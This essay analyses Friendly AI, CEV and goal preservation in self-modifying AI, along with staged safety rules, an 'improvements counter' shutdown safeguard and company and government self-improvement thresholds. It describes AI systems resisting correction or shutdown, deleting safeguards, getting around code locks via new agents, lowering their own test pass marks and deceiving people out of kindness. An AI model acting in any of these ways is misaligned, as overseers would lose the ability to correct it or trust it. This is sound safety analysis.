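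In his reply, Hibbard conflates recognising happiness with wanting it. An AI may know that a drawing is not a happy person and still produce drawings because they satisfy its goal. His proposal would work if the goal referred to happiness itself, as the AI came to understand it better. But making a goal refer to the right thing is the problem he and Yudkowsky were both trying to solve.

### Is there anything to extrapolate?

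Some critics doubt that any machine could meet the broader definitions, and Muehlhauser shared this doubt. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he told Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". Hallquist asked how an AI that was merely beneficial on the whole could be incoherent. Muehlhauser replied that perhaps only something like CEV could make a superintelligence beneficial, and that perhaps nobody would ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. His conclusion needs both suppositions. If an AI could do a great deal of good by curing diseases and otherwise leaving people alone, beneficial AI might be possible even if CEV made no sense.

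Goertzel was more pessimistic. In 2006, in a passage that a commenter quoted to Hallquist, he called Friendly AI "very likely to be unachievable for basic conceptual reasons", and in his title he blamed the complexity of the world. He preferred to guide AI by abstract goals such as compassion, growth and choice. Yudkowsky had already given a partial answer by saying that the AI need not predict any individual exactly. It might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition, and that could be enough for emergency help. This addresses the difficulty of predicting wishes, but an AI that knew what people wanted could still misjudge the effects of its actions. Goertzel's alternative also has a problem, because "compassion" needs a definition as much as "good" did.

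In 2011, Mark Waser proposed an alternative, "Rational Universal Benevolence", which would base an AI's conduct on game theory and evolutionary ethics. He accused Friendly AI of staking humanity on one untested plan, acting from fear, dividing the universe into "us vs. them" and rejecting diversity. He also objected that CEV requires an algorithm that nobody has discovered. That was true, and Yudkowsky had said that his paper described what he wanted, not how to build it. But Waser's proposal is weak in the case with the highest stakes, that of a superintelligence. Game theory gives an agent reasons to cooperate with others who can help or hurt it, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that people might be no more able to bargain with a superintelligence than chimpanzees are with people.

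More recent critics reject the idea that human disagreement hides a common answer. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) says that CEV treats disagreements about values as mistakes that better reasoning would correct. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar criticism of a story in Yudkowsky's paper, in which an atheist and a group of religious fundamentalists each consider what advice they would give if the other side were programming a superintelligence. According to the 2024 paper, the story ends with both sides agreeing on a single extrapolated volition.

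Yudkowsky claimed less than that. In the story, both sides might accept a common procedure because each fears its own errors, but he admitted he did not know whether they would still have something to fight over. He expected some agreement because he thought hatreds between groups oppose one another, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he thought it "quite unlikely" that one grand theory of morality existed. The critics' stronger objection is that CEV ranks what people would want above what they want now, which it does even if there is no single moral truth.

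Two proposals from 2026 keep part of CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner, but aims at human flourishing among many people with different goals and does not assume that their wishes converge. *Position* (2026) would add a minimum standard of honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. An AI guided by CEV alone would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of doing so out of kindness. A fixed standard would prevent this, and people could begin checking it today. Yudkowsky's objection to a bill of rights also applies to this standard. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

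### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to Friendly AI even if it works. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument and disputes it. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which people are not free if someone they don't control has the power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. A superintelligence would have this power, so people would live like the pets of a kind owner. They would still not be free if the AI consulted them first, because they could not control it. Citizens can ultimately check a government by overthrowing it, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

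Luck answers that the same reasoning would oblige people to hope that a perfectly good God does not exist. He then imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy alien civilisations before they can become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck thinks an AI that could act against them, and so would stop the destruction, is plainly better. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with interference for the right reasons, and compares this to children having as much freedom as good parenting allows. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only for the right reasons.

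Luck's example supports an AI that stops people from harming others. It gives much less support to one that overrules people for their own good, as CEV might whenever their present and extrapolated wishes differ. Yudkowsky thought that CEV avoided this problem because humanity would be following its own wishes and would move to direct voting as it grew wiser. But he also expected the programmers to set the AI "irrevocably in motion" at some point. From then on, people would be unfree by Sparrow's standard, however accurately the AI had worked out what they wanted. None of the six definitions in the table requires that people be able to refuse the AI, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's objection would have to add that condition.

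## The case for covering self-modifying systems from the start

The broader definitions already require an AI's goals to last while it rewrites itself. In 2001, long before any AI could do much to rewrite itself, Yudkowsky argued for this requirement, partly from engineering practice and partly from the size of the stakes. Later writers added an argument about why an AI would keep the goals it starts with.

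### The reach of the 2001 definition

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to any AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to whatever it might later become, "perhaps far beyond" that point. He expected later versions to differ greatly from the first, partly because an AI can add hardware and its transistors switch much faster than neurons fire.

A safety requirement that covers self-modifying systems from the start rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Suppose a bank wants to stop its AI from sending money abroad. It could withhold the password for foreign transfers, which works until the AI can guess or steal it. It could also falsely tell the AI that a clerk reviews every payment, which works until the AI checks. Yudkowsky accepted that such measures might function very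 well in the short term but thought they would "fail utterly in the long term". He also wanted designers to assume that nobody can restrain an AI by force, so a question-answering AI that is safe only because its computer is sealed does not meet his standard.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a related reason that applies even to an AI that never edits itself. The designers of a nuclear reactor can list possible failures inside it, such as a failed valve, and prepare for each one. A general AI will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users have imagined, so its designers have to check what it is trying to do instead of how it behaves in each setting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect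 the moves to lead towards a win. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the rules of chess define a win exactly and the programmers could watch Deep Blue play as many games as they liked before the match.

### Building for the heaviest load

Yudkowsky borrowed his main argument from engineering. Someone who forecasts a toll bridge's revenue is being cautious if she assumes that half the expected number of drivers will use it. The engineer who designs the bridge is being cautious if he assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought that people who discussed AI often made the forecaster's assumptions when they should have made the engineer's. He set the two side by side, and these are the main contrasts:

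| Subject | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs human help or experiments in the real world | Rapid and self-directed, with no human input during the change |
| Takeoff | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| What Friendliness must survive | Minor changes in the AI's intelligence, world view, architecture and philosophy | Drastic changes in all four |
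| Balance of power | The AI must cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own molecular manufacturing and does not need people |
| Mistakes | Someone can unplug the first version | The first version must contain no error that people cannot recover from |

According to a second list, designers should assume that the hardware is faulty, that the AI could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried, and that the programmers make basic philosophical mistakes.

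A designer can adopt these assumptions without believing them, just as an engineer can design for a column of trucks without expecting one. But Yudkowsky did believe the most important assumption, a hard takeoff, which he considered the most likely outcome as well as the cautious assumption. The evidence for a soft takeoff belongs to the case for confining safety work to present systems, but people who expect one can reject his forecast and still accept his advice about design.

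The advice assumes that a design fit for the hardest case will also work for easier ones. Yudkowsky compared this to a minivan crossing a bridge designed for tanks. The assumption holds for bridges because only the weight changes, but it may not hold for AI. Suppose a design is safe because the AI works out what people want and does it. A superintelligence might do this well, while an early version might misunderstand people badly and cause accidents that a simple list of prohibited actions would have prevented. Yudkowsky expected a more intelligent AI to be better at learning Friendliness, provided it wanted to learn. Designers who follow his advice therefore still need to protect people from the AI while it is weak.

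### What the stakes argument can support

Yudkowsky also argued from the number of lives at risk. A traffic-control AI could harm a few million drivers and pedestrians, whereas a superintelligence with molecular manufacturing could affect billions of people and the whole human future. On a strict calculation, he wrote, a 0.1 per cent chance of the superintelligence should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. With six billion people, roughly the world's population in 2001, the figures are:

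0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000

The calculation compares what people could lose, but someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how much the work would help. Suppose a year's work on the traffic controller would cut the chance of a disaster that kills all six million by 10 percentage points. That saves 600,000 lives on average. If the same year spent on superintelligence would cut the chance of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives at all, the work saves 600 lives on average:

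0.001 × 6,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 600

Traffic safety is then a thousand times better as a use of the year. If superintelligence is 50 per cent likely and the work cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the average number of lives saved rises to three million, and work on superintelligence is five times better. The conclusion depends on how likely superintelligence is and how much the work cuts the risk. Nobody knew either number in 2001, and the 0.1 per cent figure concerns only one of them.

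The calculation can also be used to rank almost any far-fetched danger above traffic safety. Yudkowsky wrote that the consequences grow the farther one looks into the future. If the future could hold a million billion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it means a million lives lost on average. He seems to have been wary of this reasoning, because he said he was not "a strictly arithmetical utilitarian" and concluded only that planners should consider the relative stakes as well as the relative probabilities. That conclusion is sound, and his own argument hardly needed to rely on a tiny probability, given what he expected of takeoff.

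### Would early work help?

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker, asked whether MIRI's technical work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out. Yudkowsky replied that he had never had much hope of approaching some project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. The project would have to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". He knew of no technique for making a powerful AI Friendly after it had been built in some arbitrary way.

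His answer supports setting the requirement early, but it also implies that outsiders can achieve little if builders ignore their results until the end. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought the choice was less stark. In his view, the more technical safety work people do, the later in a project developers can add safety. Building it in from the start needs the least technical work but much more effort to persuade developers.

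Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked which parts of a system the requirement had to cover. As an example, he asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system in a Friendly AI if Google had trained it without any thought for safety. Yudkowsky was mostly willing to, if the system only recognised things and made no decisions. He worried much more about the parts that choose actions and control self-modification, because an error there can "twist the future purpose of the system". This distinction makes the requirement more practical, since engineers could concentrate on a small part of the machine. But it fits today's language models poorly, because they do not store their goals in a separate part.

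Yudkowsky also doubted that testing could replace design. If an AI behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.03 per cent of the time, but only under the conditions of the trials. A superintelligent AI operates under conditions that no earlier trial could include. Steinhardt agreed that superintelligence would be harder to make safe than a Mars probe, but thought this was a reason to rely less on formal proof and more on statistical methods. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would still reason in probabilities, and that proof was needed mainly at the core of self-modification, where even a small chance of error would recur with every change.

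### Why an AI would keep its goals

Requirements for later versions would be pointless if an AI's original goals had no influence on them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that they would. He used "drive" for a tendency that an advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave the year before, goes through the reasoning:

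1. An AI that pursues a goal benefits from better algorithms, because the improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. It therefore has a reason to modify itself.
2. If a modification accidentally alters the goal, the AI will spend the rest of its existence pursuing something else. Judged by its present goal, that is a terrible result.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to study itself before it changes anything, to state its goal clearly, and to protect that statement from damage.

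Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had previously wanted. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he would know that he would probably then kill them. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that makes paperclips and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It decides by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip goal nearly always wins.

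Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An AI might have a strange goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as keeping the number stored there at zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save space, if it never expected to use that part. Or it might add a desire for costly revenge and show it to a rival as a deterrent. He thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

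He also argued that designers could not solve the problem by forbidding self-improvement, because an intelligent system would treat a lock on its code as an obstacle to get around. If its makers gave it a revulsion against editing itself, it could build another agent to do the work, or run a new layer of software on top of the old and edit that. His evidence that self-improvement is a "force of nature" was weaker: he cited the eight billion dollars that people were spending on human self-improvement, which shows only that people like the idea.

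### When the argument fails

Omohundro's conclusion depends on how the AI judges the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises his argument and concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. For example, an agent that makes 100 paperclips a day and has ten days left could swap its goal for one that awards 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. If it judges all ten days by its current goal, keeping that goal scores 1,000 and swapping scores 0, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, keeping scores 1,000 and swapping scores 10,000, so it swaps.

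Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. On their account, an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objected with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and leave the wall unfinished. The critic thinks she acts irrationally if she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and her choice prevents one. This seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue, but it does not follow if she wants only to act well on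 whatever goal she has at the time. Southan accepted in the discussion that AIs might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, and called one such argument plausible. The dispute therefore leaves open what kind of agents developers will build.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a kind of agent that, under certain assumptions, has no reason to resist changes to its goal. The agent plans as if its present goal will govern all its future actions, even though someone might change that goal. Real settings may not fully satisfy the assumptions. Such an agent also has no reason to protect a good goal from corruption, so its makers would have to protect the goal themselves.

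The argument has another gap, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies in the parallel claim that an AI will resist being switched off. Survival may help an AI achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all of them together, and the same is true of keeping a goal. If an AI wants to make paperclips and to obey its owners, and they ask it to stop making paperclips, it has a reason to keep the paperclip goal and a reason to give it up. Which reason prevails depends on how strongly it holds each goal.

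None of this refutes Omohundro, who said that designers could counteract a drive. It does mean that nobody can take goal preservation for granted.

### A durable mistake

Where the argument holds, an AI would try to keep its original goal whether or not its designers got that goal right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw the hopeful conclusion that even an AI with free access to its own source code need not turn hostile, so "an initial choice of mind design can have lasting effects". But the same reasoning implies that an AI built to make paperclips would resist its owners' attempts to correct it, because the correction would lead to fewer paperclips.

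Mistaken goals are also harder to detect than mistaken beliefs. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky said that with beliefs "reality bites back". An AI that believes objects fall upwards will make bad predictions, and the rest of the system can detect the error. But if an error alters a tenth of its utility function, no observation will reveal the error to the other nine-tenths. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such crude goals would probably have other faults that would stop it from functioning before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI could work without being safe. His argument is stronger, at least for faults that affect only the AI's goals, because a program that plans well for the wrong result gives its makers no sign of failure until they see the result.

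People can also choose the wrong values for an AI without making any technical error. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of ancient Greeks building machines that keep slavery. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who imagine Archimedes building such an AI, add that unstable morals would not have helped, since most random changes to a moral code are nonsense. The AI would have needed some way to tell moral progress from mere change, even though Archimedes could not have explained the difference himself.

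In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed preserving the AI's desire to learn what is Friendly, rather than a fixed list of rules. He divided the problem into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how the AI learns this) and structure (what makes it want to learn). He considered mistakes in content a small risk because an AI with the right structure could repair them. Mistakes in structure are more dangerous because an AI that does not want correction has no reason to start wanting it. Its makers must therefore at least make it want correction before it can resist them.

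### When a goal loses its meaning

The physicist Max Tegmark doubted that any goal could survive a large enough increase in understanding. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepts that a self-improving AI has a reason to keep its goals, but points out that it also has a reason to build a better model of the world, and that the two may conflict. He imagines an AI with the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that they have no souls. Its goal no longer refers to anything, even though the AI has not altered the goal or lost interest in it.

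Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute had already named this problem an "ontological crisis", where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes his attempt to solve a very small version. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for a translation between the two models that made their predictions about the agent's movements and observations agree as closely as possible. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors almost exactly, and split the middle position of the new corridor about equally between the two middle positions of the old one. After translation, the right-hand end still had a value of 1 and every other position a value of 0, as common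 sense suggests.

The result is less clear for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left. The same translation gives the third position in the new corridor a value of about 0.5 and the fourth a value of 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is reasonable if it cared about being next to the right-hand end, but wrong if it cared about its distance from the left. Both descriptions fit the same position in the old corridor, so the original goal doesn't show which one its programmer meant.

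De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models. It also doesn't obviously help with goals about souls, which have no counterpart in the new model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, still listed ontological crises among them. People do get through milder cases. For example, they still wanted warm houses after physicists explained heat as the motion of particles, because warm and cold houses still differ under the new theory. Most human goals may survive a change of model in the same way, but Tegmark is right that nobody can be sure of this beforehand.

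Tegmark's second argument is that an AI that understands itself might come to find its goal banal and subvert it, as people who use contraceptives subvert the goal of spreading their genes. The comparison does not support his conclusion, because people never had that goal to abandon. As he says himself, they feel loyal only to the emotional preferences that evolution gave them, such as the desire for sex. The example does show that a process meant to produce one goal can produce a different one. That is a serious problem for anyone who trains an AI, but it arises before the AI has modified anything.

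He also argues that nobody has found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. Goals that refer only to physical quantities, such as entropy or the computing capacity of the universe, would keep their meaning however much the AI learned, but would give it no reason to keep people alive. Even the total amount of consciousness is a poor goal, since it might favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones. This objection is strong against an AI built around one fixed formula for the universe, but weaker against an AI that keeps asking people what they meant when its model changes, because it does not need a permanent definition.

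The difficulty Tegmark raises applies to any AI that learns, even one that never modifies its own code. This is another reason to plan for later versions, but it also makes it less likely that anyone can fully meet the requirement.

### Assumptions that make the problem impossible

Designers can always imagine a worse case, and Yudkowsky conceded that they can make their assumptions "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible". He was not sure any programming or training could produce something lasting in the system that begins the takeoff if that system is stupid enough. He also thought letting a diverse population of AIs compete and evolve would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

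But both cases resemble entries in Yudkowsky's lists. One cautious assumption was that open-ended self-improvement can begin in a system without general intelligence, and another was that there may be many AIs with different goals, possibly evolving. A designer who adopted every assumption at once might be attempting something he suspected nobody could do. His lists make more sense as challenges to attempt than as conditions that every AI must meet.

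That is roughly how he used them. He advised designers not to give up too soon, because meeting a harsh assumption might be easier than they expected. For example, he thought AI would run on fairly ordinary hardware at first, but considered it fair to require a method that would still work if radiation flipped bits in the machine's memory. Friendliness too fragile to survive flipped bits would probably not survive a change of architecture either. He wanted to "oversolve" the problem, with plenty of margin, because something unanticipated always happens.

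This advice works for flipped bits, which engineers know how to handle, but it gives no guidance when the harsh assumption is the realistic one and nobody can design for it. If an engineer cannot make a bridge strong enough for tanks, she can post a weight limit, and the bridge is still useful. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how far a system may change itself and to raise the safety requirements along with the limit. But a weight limit works only if drivers obey it, and Omohundro expected a capable AI to look for ways around any barrier to improving itself.

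## The case for requirements that rise with the power to self-modify

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed less demanding rules for companies than for his own project. Under these rules, companies would do more safety work as their AI gained more power to change itself. Most current rules on self-improvement follow this pattern, whether companies, scientists or governments wrote them.

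A company that sells software for finding patterns in sales data will not pay for safeguards against superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how to build some of those safeguards. If the requirements start small and grow with a system's power to modify itself, the company can meet them at each stage, and engineers can learn from systems that are still too weak to do much harm.

### The staged rules of 2001

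Yudkowsky thought the safety a commercial AI needs depends on its ability to improve itself, its present intelligence, the intelligence its makers expect it to reach, and its computing power. He gave no formula for combining these. Including expected intelligence makes the rule stricter than one based only on the present system, but a company that underestimates its own progress will do too little about safety. He accepted that companies would have limited time for this work and might not want an overcautious product, such as a data-mining system that argues with the chief executive about layoffs.

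He had two rules for a company that thought its AI might eventually surpass humans. The "one step in advance" rule covers structure, the part of the design that makes an AI want to be right and accept correction. Developers should build each piece of structure one stage before the AI needs it. The main stages are:

- The AI becomes able to resist changes to its goals, or to realise that a change would work against them. By then it must treat its goals as possibly mistaken and its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones.
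- The AI becomes able to doubt the basis of its whole moral outlook. By then it must know how its code came to exist, and accept that the design of its goal system may be wrong as well as the goals.
- The AI acquires real general intelligence. By then it must have well-understood principles for judging moral questions, and its programmers must have tested its ability to correct itself.

The "90/10" rule applies to content, the AI's knowledge of which decisions are right. If a complete moral education would take 100 months of programmers' work, the company does only the ten months that provide nine-tenths of the benefit. This suits ordinary products, but the situations that matter most when an AI begins to rewrite itself are rare and could easily fall in the missing tenth. Yudkowsky could accept this gap because he expected an AI with the right structure to fill it.

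He called forward compatibility the primary goal of commercial safety, meaning that today's product should leave room for stronger safeguards later. Suppose a program that schedules lorries has the goal of keeping drivers rested and uses that goal to work out a limit on their hours. Programmers can later turn that limit into a fixed rule that runs faster. If they had started with forty fixed rules scattered through the code, they would struggle to recover the purpose behind them. Developers of neural networks cannot follow this advice directly, since training does not produce a readable list of goals.

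A company might still fall behind its own AI. In Yudkowsky's account, a hard takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its code, and neither depends on how much safety work anyone has done. He therefore proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI puts off further improvement while its programmers catch up. He thought this could work until the AI understood its programmers well enough to anticipate everything they might tell it. Even so, the wait would make him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous". He also admitted that a company that had followed only the one-step and 90/10 rules would have a lot of work left if a takeoff began and might not be able to finish it quickly.

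### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky wanted some safeguard even in primitive systems. When Lenat switched on Eurisko, people were safe only because a hard takeoff was impossible, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the risk. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists allegedly put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million and still thought the risk deserved a paper.

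His safeguard was an "improvements counter", which he explained with an imaginary program called RSIS that resembles Eurisko. The counter adds one whenever RSIS creates or improves a rule of thumb, tunes a parameter successfully or makes a discovery. On an average day the count reaches 1,000. If it reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, the safeguard pages the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts RSIS down. The safeguard checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a lot in an hour.

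A more general version counts only improvements that no human has validated. Programmers can press a button to approve all changes made more than half an hour ago, which removes them from the count. If the programmers take two weeks off, RSIS keeps running, since it makes only about 14,000 improvements in that time at its usual rate. If it speeds up to 10,000 an hour, they can let it continue but must press the button about every four and a half hours, because each press leaves the 5,000 changes from the last half hour in the count.

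This version covers a case that the first one misses. If RSIS makes a steady 49,000 improvements a day, it does 49 times its normal work without reaching the 24-hour limit. But if nobody validates the changes, the second counter reaches 50,000 after about 24.5 hours.

Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too drastic. He preferred to alert the programmers at 10,000 unvalidated changes, stop self-improvement at 50,000, and shut the program down only if the count still reached 51,000. Programmers could also pause self-improvement during ordinary maintenance so that the program didn't change while they worked on it.

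He acknowledged that the counter measures the number of improvements but not their quality. Suppose each improvement multiplies capability by 1.00001. After 50,000 of them, the program is about 1.65 times as capable as before. If each multiplies it by 1.0001, the program is about 148 times as capable when the counter reaches the same limit. The counter also fails if the AI reaches general intelligence within the first 50,000 improvements.

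An AI that can read its own code might also delete the counter, perhaps because it looks like a bug. A more capable AI might notice that it had been switched off for eight hours and try to prevent that from happening again. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a reason to stop, namely the belief that improving itself without outside guidance could make it unfriendly later. In his example, the AI values further growth at +1,000 until it reaches 50,000 unwatched changes, then at −100, and after 51,000 at −10,000. The AI keeps the improvements it has already made but no longer wants more. This deals with the difficulty Omohundro raised about locks, provided the AI has the goal its programmers tried to give it.

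Yudkowsky called the programmed counter "only a makeshift safeguard", but he wanted one in every recursively self-improving system because it was easy to build.

### Declarations and company thresholds

Later declarations have the same aim but are much less specific. Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a California conference in 2017, calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. The principle does not describe the measures. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The red line also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

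The Beijing rule is like the counter for unvalidated changes with the limit set at zero. The rule is clear, but it depends on how people review changes before approving them. A change counts as approved whether an engineer reads and understands it or clicks a button 300 times a day without reading.

AI companies have written more detailed thresholds. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and confirmed in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's thresholds below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

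| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | Central logs of all critical development work, security research, alignment assessments, and public risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
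| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a review of the safety argument before large-scale use inside the company |

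These thresholds mostly concern an AI's ability to do research, whether it edits itself or builds a successor. They therefore cover the companies' actual work better than a rule about programs that rewrite their own code would. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. This difference matters because a model can help design its successor without being released.

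Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a doubled pace as two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company at the doubled pace would make in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace, since they may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

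Anthropic changed the definition in July 2026 to settle how it applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research but a chip shortage halves it. Progress continues at its old rate, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue. That reasoning is sound while the shortage lasts. If the shortage ends, the pace could double without any change in the AI, so the company would have to predict the increase to act in time. Anthropic noted that the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

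A company's commitments when it crosses the line have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in 2026, partly because one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

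### Two laws that rely on company rules

The full requirements of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no threshold for self-improvement, so each company has to choose its own.

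The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must assess four risks, including loss of control, and define tiers of risk with suitable safeguards. The capabilities they should consider include self-improvement and automating AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks.

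GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both the California law and the EU's rules. This spared lawmakers from inventing technical standards for a field that changes every few months. But it also means that regulators can more easily check whether a company kept its promises than whether those promises were good enough.

### Rules for configurations

A threshold for a model's abilities can miss differences in how people use it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. A configuration includes the people, tools and permissions around a model. For example, one company might use a model to suggest code that an engineer accepts or rejects. Another might let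 the same model run overnight, changing the training procedure, training a successor, grading it and starting again. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result at both companies, although only the second lets the model run the whole cycle.

Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), a column from the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating by capability and proposes five tiers based on the work an AI does:

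1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra restrictions.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal needs an isolated computer and complete logs.
3. An AI that forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure needs limits on its resources and permissions, and tests by outsiders.
4. An AI that does most of the research and development needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
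5. Full recursive self-improvement without supervision is forbidden in principle, and any experiment needs the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

The column also proposes four gates, which restrict what an AI may modify, what resources it may use, how it evaluates changes and what its makers may deploy. The evaluation gate is the most useful, because it stops a system from deciding whether its own proposed changes are safe. An AI that could lower its own pass mark from 95 tests to 50 would fail this requirement no matter how weak it was.

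The lower tiers are easier to apply than the higher ones. An inspector can see whether a program has a fixed goal. To decide whether an AI does "most" of a company's research, she would have to weigh thousands of small tasks against a few important decisions. An AI might write nearly all the code while people still choose every research question, which is roughly how the column describes Anthropic's use of Claude. A company in that position would want to be placed in the third tier, while its critics would want it in the fourth.

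### The challenge to name one regulation

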